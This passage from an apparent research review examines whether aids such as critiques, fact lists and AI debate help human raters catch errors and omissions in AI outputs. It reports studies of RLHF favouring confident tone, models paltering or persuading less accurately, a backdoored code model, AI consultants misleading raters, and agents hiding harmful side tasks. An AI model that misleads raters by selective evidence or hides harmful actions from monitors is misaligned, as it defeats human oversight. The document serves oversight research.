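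The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The gap was wider for assertive outputs and narrower for cautious ones. The researchers' annotations are an imperfect standard, since the researchers knew what they hoped to find. But the researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, while the crowdworkers found more. This suggests that the crowdworkers were partly judging tone.

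Quality ratings also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), so training on approval could favour confident language. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings. This is weak evidence because it comes from one model, which differed from the others in many ways. The study had no category for omissions, but removing caveats can make a text more assertive, so raters who reward confidence may also reward missing caveats.

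More recent evidence comes from political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models in conversations with 76,977 people on 707 political issues, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Additional training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and prompting by as much as 27 percent. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate. The researchers attribute the gain in persuasion to the models' ability to retrieve and use large amounts of information quickly.

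A rater checking such an output would have more false claims to find, and perhaps more claims to check. But the participants were people whose opinions the models tried to change, and nobody asked them to look for flaws. The accuracy figures also don't count omissions, including selective evidence.

Models can make more selective statements without additional training. In Liang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini paltered 9.7 percent more often when instructed to serve both the user and a company with different interests. Adding a left- or right-leaning viewpoint to political questions raised the share of Llama 3.3's responses that contained paltering from 0 to 19 percent.

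### Can planted flaws stand in for these outputs?

A person who plants a flaw, as in the experiments with summaries, code and patient messages, usually has to guess what raters will miss. Training on approval can sample many outputs and reinforce those that raters approve, including ones no person would have thought of. Instructing a model to persuade falls between these methods, because the model can use what it has already learned about persuasion but gets no feedback from the raters.

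Wen and colleagues found a sharp difference of this kind with a probe, an automatic detector that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether its output is bad. Earlier researchers had tested a probe on a model they had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared in the prompt. That probe scored 99.3 percent at separating good programs from bad ones, where guessing would score 50. A similar probe did little better than guessing on programs from the model trained with RLHF.

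Chandna and colleagues' criticisms do not remove this difference, but they make it less clear which kind of model resembles a commercial one. A probe is also very different from a human rater with a critique or a fact list. Still, an aid tested only on planted flaws may not work as well on flaws that remain after a model is trained to win approval.

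## Do the aids still work when an AI argues for the wrong answer?

An AI assistant can mislead raters as well as help them. In an experiment on claims about COVID-19, people's accuracy fell from 61 percent to 37 percent when they consulted an AI that argued for the wrong verdict. People who heard two AIs argue opposite sides became somewhat more accurate. The second AI seems to help mainly by supplying evidence that the first left out, so it may add little when raters can find that evidence themselves. The experiments in this section measured whether people's answers were correct, and none measured how many omissions raters found.

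### One AI arguing, or two

Researchers study this problem with two set-ups. In consultancy, one AI, the consultant, argues for an answer that researchers assign it. This answer is wrong half the time. The rater does not know when it is wrong, but can ask the consultant questions before deciding. In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and the rater chooses between them. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise models on questions that people cannot check alone. Debate should reward models for telling the truth if refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

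Consultancy is a direct test of selective evidence, because a consultant with the wrong answer does best by quoting what supports it and leaving out the rest. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes consultancy as a worst-case variant of RLHF. In both, a rater deals with a single expert who may be unreliable, but in consultancy the expert is deliberately dishonest half the time. A model trained with RLHF may well be right more than half the time.

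The migraine trial shows how the two set-ups differ. Suppose a rater who has not seen the report must decide whether the drug eased the burden of migraine on every measure or only on some. The right answer is "only on some", because days off work fell equally in both groups. A consultant assigned to argue for the wrong answer quotes the report's finding that migraine days fell from 10 to 6 on the drug and from 10 to 8 on the placebo. The rater asks what else the trial measured. The consultant replies that the trial lasted twelve weeks and had 200 people in each group, so the result is solid. The consultant's quotes are all genuine, and the rater's only clue is that the reply did not answer the question.

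In a debate, the opponent quotes the next line of the report: "Days off work fell equally in both groups." The first debater can only play this down, perhaps by arguing that people take days off for many reasons. The rater has now seen the evidence but may still choose the wrong answer.

Neither debater has any reason to mention the fainting, because it is irrelevant to the question. Debate brings out omissions that would change the answer, so a developer who wants to find other omissions has to ask about them. If the question were whether a summary leaves out anything a patient needs to know, one debater would have to search the report for something like the fainting. If neither debater knows about the earlier, larger trial, the rater will not learn of it from them.

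### Why the early experiments disagreed

In the first experiments, people wrote the arguments in place of models that could argue well. The questions came from QuALITY, the reading test described earlier. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave people one argument for each of two answers and found no benefit. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments by professional writers, who earned a bonus when a rater chose their answer.

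The follow-up used 16 raters, the better-performing half of a pilot group. They had up to five minutes per judgement and could look at the passage. They always saw short quotations that the writers on both sides had picked, and sometimes the arguments too. With quotations alone, they chose the right answer 74.8 percent of the time and the wrong one 17.5 percent, and otherwise abstained. When they also saw arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2 percent of the time and wrong 20.7 percent, which was not a statistically significant difference.

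Michael and colleagues got a better result a year later. Their raters could not read the story. They relied on what the debaters wrote and on short quotations, which the software checked against the story and highlighted. Each debater could quote up to 250 characters per round and a consultant twice as many, so both set-ups offered the same amount of evidence. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and raters. Raters chose the right answer in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

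The two results are compatible because the studies compared different things. In the follow-up by Parrish and colleagues, raters saw both sides' quotations in every condition, so the comparison measured only what the arguments added. In the consultancies of Michael's study, raters saw only the quotations that one side had chosen, so debate added the other side's quotations as well as its arguments. Together, the studies suggest that seeing the other side's evidence helps raters more than seeing its arguments. This agrees with Jain and colleagues' finding that raters who could search the web became no more accurate when they saw opposing arguments.

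Verified quotations prevent a consultant from inventing evidence, but not from withholding it. Michael and colleagues attributed 52 percent of the raters' errors in consultancy to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. In debate, they attributed 46 percent of errors to the honest debater missing an important argument or passage. An opponent, like a critic, therefore helps against an omission only if it detects the omission.

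Some errors were the raters' own. Raters could end a session whenever they liked, and their score was

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A rater whose confidence in the right answer rises from 80 to 90 percent adds 0.17 to their score, more than three times the penalty for a round. But in a third of the debates that raters got wrong, the rater stopped after one round or immediately after switching answers, before the debaters could respond to the rater's final reasoning.

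When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate was no better than consultancy. The researchers thought GPT-4 might not yet be skilled enough at deceiving or arguing. Khan and colleagues (2024) later had language models argue about texts that the raters could not see. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that human raters reached up to 88 percent accuracy in those debates. *Confirmation bias* reports that when raters in the same experiments heard from only one adviser, a consultant, stronger consultants won more agreement, which made the verdicts less accurate.

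Debate could help because the rater hears both sides or because each side has to answer the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates these effects, though with a language model as the judge. On the harder questions, the judge was right 56.7 percent of the time after hearing one consultant, 62.0 percent after hearing two consultants that argued for opposite answers without responding to each other, and 65.7 percent after a debate. More than half of the gain therefore came from hearing the other side. Debates with one turn worked as well as debates with two.

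### Contested claims about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues tested debate on claims that people already had opinions about. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical masks. Participants judged each claim true or false, spent three rounds with either one or two copies of GPT-4o, and then judged it again. The AIs had reference sources and cited them.

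Overall, accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with consultancy. The small drop with consultancy is the average of a large benefit and a large harm. The two consultancy rows below are calculated from the published breakdown.

| What participants heard | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consultant arguing for the right verdict | 218 | 62% | 84% |
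| A consultant arguing for the wrong verdict | 230 | 61% | 37% |
| A debate | 448 | 63% | 70% |

The harm was greatest among participants who began with the right verdict and faced a consultant who argued against it. Only 49.3 percent of them kept the right verdict. The figure was 39.5 percent among those with mainstream views, so general agreement with the scientific consensus did not protect people from a wrong argument about a particular claim. When participants began with the wrong verdict and the consultant defended it, 18.9 percent still changed to the right one.

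A single adviser could give higher average accuracy than debate if it were right often enough, as with the AI verdicts in the Google DeepMind experiment. At the rates in the table, consultancy would match debate if the consultant argued for the right verdict about 70 percent of the time, though raters would still accept most of its mistakes.

The researchers also had two language models classify the tactics in each session. Both models labelled about 67 percent of debates as using conflicting evidence, compared with 43 to 56 percent of consultancies. This fits the idea that an opponent brings out evidence that a lone adviser omits, although the models classified types of argument and did not check which facts were missing. Each participant also completed several sessions, so the results rest on fewer independent judgements than sessions.

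### Unfamiliar science

The newest of these trials is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 507 participants judged one case about a scientific or technological development that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half began with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant, and debaters had three turns of up to 100 words. Unlike in Michael's study, the debaters had no source text hidden from the rater.

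Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = 0.028), while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3 percent before and 48.8 after. But the debate group started lower, below the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers. A person who loses faith in a wrong answer and then guesses will be right half the time, so part of the rise could reflect doubt rather than understanding. The consultancy group started slightly above 50 percent, so it had no such room to improve. The published percentages imply about 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, and with groups of that size the 9-point gap in final accuracy could be due to chance.

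Combining raters' votes helped more than letting raters confer. When Carro and colleagues grouped raters and weighted each vote by the rater's confidence, accuracy after the debate reached 65.3 percent, but discussion among raters made no measurable difference. Debate was less dependable when language models replaced the human raters. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

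### An assistant that is usually right

Researchers tell consultants to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Most assistants argue for wrong answers less often and without being told to, and their users know that the assistants are usually right. *Confirmation bias* simulated this situation with 192 people, who each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. The questions covered law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, and the model's own answer was right on three of the four. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

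Reading both arguments made people more cautious about the model's answer. On average, a person who began with 50 percent confidence in that answer would have moved to about 83 percent without the arguments and about 74 percent with them. Final accuracy was 69 percent without the arguments and 73 percent with them, not a significant improvement. The model alone scored 75 percent. The benefit mentioned earlier, on questions the model got wrong, comes from an exploratory analysis.

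In a second study, people could check a model's long answers by searching online. They became more confident in the answers afterwards, even the wrong ones. Being able to look for contrary evidence is therefore not enough if people mostly look for confirmation.

### Showing two answers or splitting the question

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested two more aids on a much wider range of questions. They collected 1,886 items from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, factual questions, long texts and conversations in which an AI may be deceiving someone. About 420 people with fact-checking experience answered the items unaided. The researchers also had GPT-5-mini answer each item 20 times and took its most common answer.

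On the 952 items used for the main comparison, the AI was right 68.9 percent of the time and the raters' majority verdict was right 49.9 percent of the time. Sending the AI's least confident answers to people, as in the Google DeepMind study, raised accuracy only to 69.3 percent. The AI was wrong and the raters were right on only 8.9 percent of items, so even a perfect choice of which items to send to people could have added only about 9 points.

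The researchers then tried the aids on items where the AI was least confident. With one aid, raters saw the AI's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each. With the other, the AI split the question into about nine parts and answered them, and the rater helped with those where the AI's confidence was below 0.8. The AI then combined the results into a final answer. The table gives accuracy on the 122 test items.

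| | Individual raters | Majority of raters |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 28.4% | 35.2% |
| AI's two likeliest answers | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| Question split into parts | 26.3% | 29.5% |
| AI alone | 37.7% | 37.7% |

Showing two answers raised individual accuracy by about 10 points, to roughly the AI's own level. Most of this gain came from items the AI had answered correctly, where raters improved by 17.4 points (p = 0.006). Where the AI was wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.213). When raters' answers were combined by majority vote, the overall gain was only 3.3 points.

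Xu and colleagues call this pattern over-reliance. It is milder than the problem in the COVID-19 experiment, because there is no sign that raters did worse with the aid when the AI was wrong. But the aid did not clearly help them catch the AI's mistakes either. Raters tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. Two answers from one model therefore differ from a debate, in which each side has to make the best case for its answer.

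Splitting questions into parts gave uneven results. By majority vote, accuracy rose by 10 points on factual questions that required searching, by 25 on QuALITY and by 18 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. These figures cover only 20, 16 and 11 items respectively, so the last gain amounts to two questions. On QuALITY, the AI passed 0.5 percent of the parts to raters, and the final accuracy of 62.5 percent was the same as the AI's alone, so the gain came from using the AI's answers rather than from helping people to read. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 41.7 points. The researchers write that both aids improved accuracy on the low-confidence items, but by their figures splitting the questions lowered overall accuracy on them.

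### Spotting deception

The worst results for splitting were on detecting deception. Raters read a conversation or a record of an AI's actions and decided whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. There were three sources:

- In Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor might be trying to get the user to do something unsafe, such as clicking a suspicious link.
- In SHADE-Arena, an AI agent might be carrying out a harmful task alongside its official one.
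- In Web of Lies, an assistant might be defending a wrong answer to a factual question.

Without an aid, the majority verdict was right on 9 of the 17 test items. After splitting, it was right on none, according to a table in the paper's appendix, although the paper's text says that splitting had zero effect on these tasks. The AI had split up the surface content of the conversations, for instance turning a chat about gardening into questions about gardening, and none of its questions addressed whether the assistant was acting suspiciously. A fact list that leaves out the important facts can fail in the same way.

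Unaided raters did better, though not as well as their scores suggest. On the larger test set, individuals correctly judged 73.3 percent of the Web of Lies conversations. In the full collection, 67 of the 100 conversations were deceptive, so a rater who called everything suspicious would have scored about 67 percent. Each of those 67 had persuaded a real user to abandon a correct answer or had lowered the user's confidence in it by more than 20 points. Without separate detection and false-alarm rates, it is hard to tell how well raters recognised them. On SHADE-Arena, individuals scored 43.8 percent, well below the score for calling everything suspicious.

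On these tasks, the AI's confidence did not indicate whether its verdict was correct. Given one correct verdict and one incorrect verdict, the AI was more confident in the correct one about 50 percent of the time, no better than chance. Sending people only the low-confidence items would therefore not be a useful way to choose which possible deceptions they review.

### The missing experiment

None of the experiments described so far tested an aid on both ordinary and persuasive outputs while scoring omissions separately. Saunders and colleagues gave raters critiques of misleading summaries but counted omissions and errors together. Wen and colleagues compared outputs before and after RLHF but gave raters no aid. The debate and consultancy experiments scored which answer people chose, not whether they found omissions.

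An experiment could start with short reports like the one on the migraine drug. For each report, experts would list what a particular reader needs to know before anyone writes a summary. The researchers would then prepare a sound summary, a summary with a wrong figure and a summary that omits a needed fact. Each would have an ordinary and a persuasive version. To make the persuasive versions, the researchers could have a model write many summaries with the same flaw, show them to a separate group of unaided raters, and keep those that the most raters approve. Selecting summaries this way imitates training a model on human approval while holding the flaw constant. A second set of summaries could come from a model actually trained on approval, and experts would label the flaws in them.

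Half of the raters would work without an aid and half with one, such as a critique or a fact list. Each rater would see only one summary of a given report, since comparing two would reveal the flaw. Raters would have to name the flaw, so that a vague suspicion would not count as finding an omission, and the sound summaries would show how often they raised false alarms. For omissions, the detection rates might be:

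| | Ordinary summaries | Persuasive summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 30% | 20% |
| Aid | 50% | 30% |

In this invented result, the aid still helps with persuasive summaries, but its benefit falls from 20 points to 10. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of size d in the benefit, at the usual significance level, each of the four groups needs about

n = (2.8 ÷ d)² × sum of p(1 − p) over the four groups

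where p is a group's detection rate. With d = 0.10, this gives 784 × 0.83, or about 650 judgements per group. The four groups would need 2,600 judgements of summaries with omissions. Using as many summaries with errors and as many sound ones would bring the total to 7,800. At ten minutes each, that is 1,300 hours of rating, and somewhat more to allow for people who judge several summaries. Jain and colleagues recruited raters for 800 hours in their first wave alone, so the cost is not prohibitive.

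A developer who uses an aid in training would also reward the model for outputs that get past raters who have the aid. The researchers should therefore select persuasive summaries again, this time using aided raters, and test the aid on the new set. An aid might catch most of the omissions that fool unaided raters but miss those in the new set.

Finally, some raters should get a misleading aid. For Summary B, this could be a fact list that omits the fainting, or a critique that mentions only the missing group sizes. If these raters found the omission less often than raters with no aid, the difference would measure how much harm a misleading aid can do.
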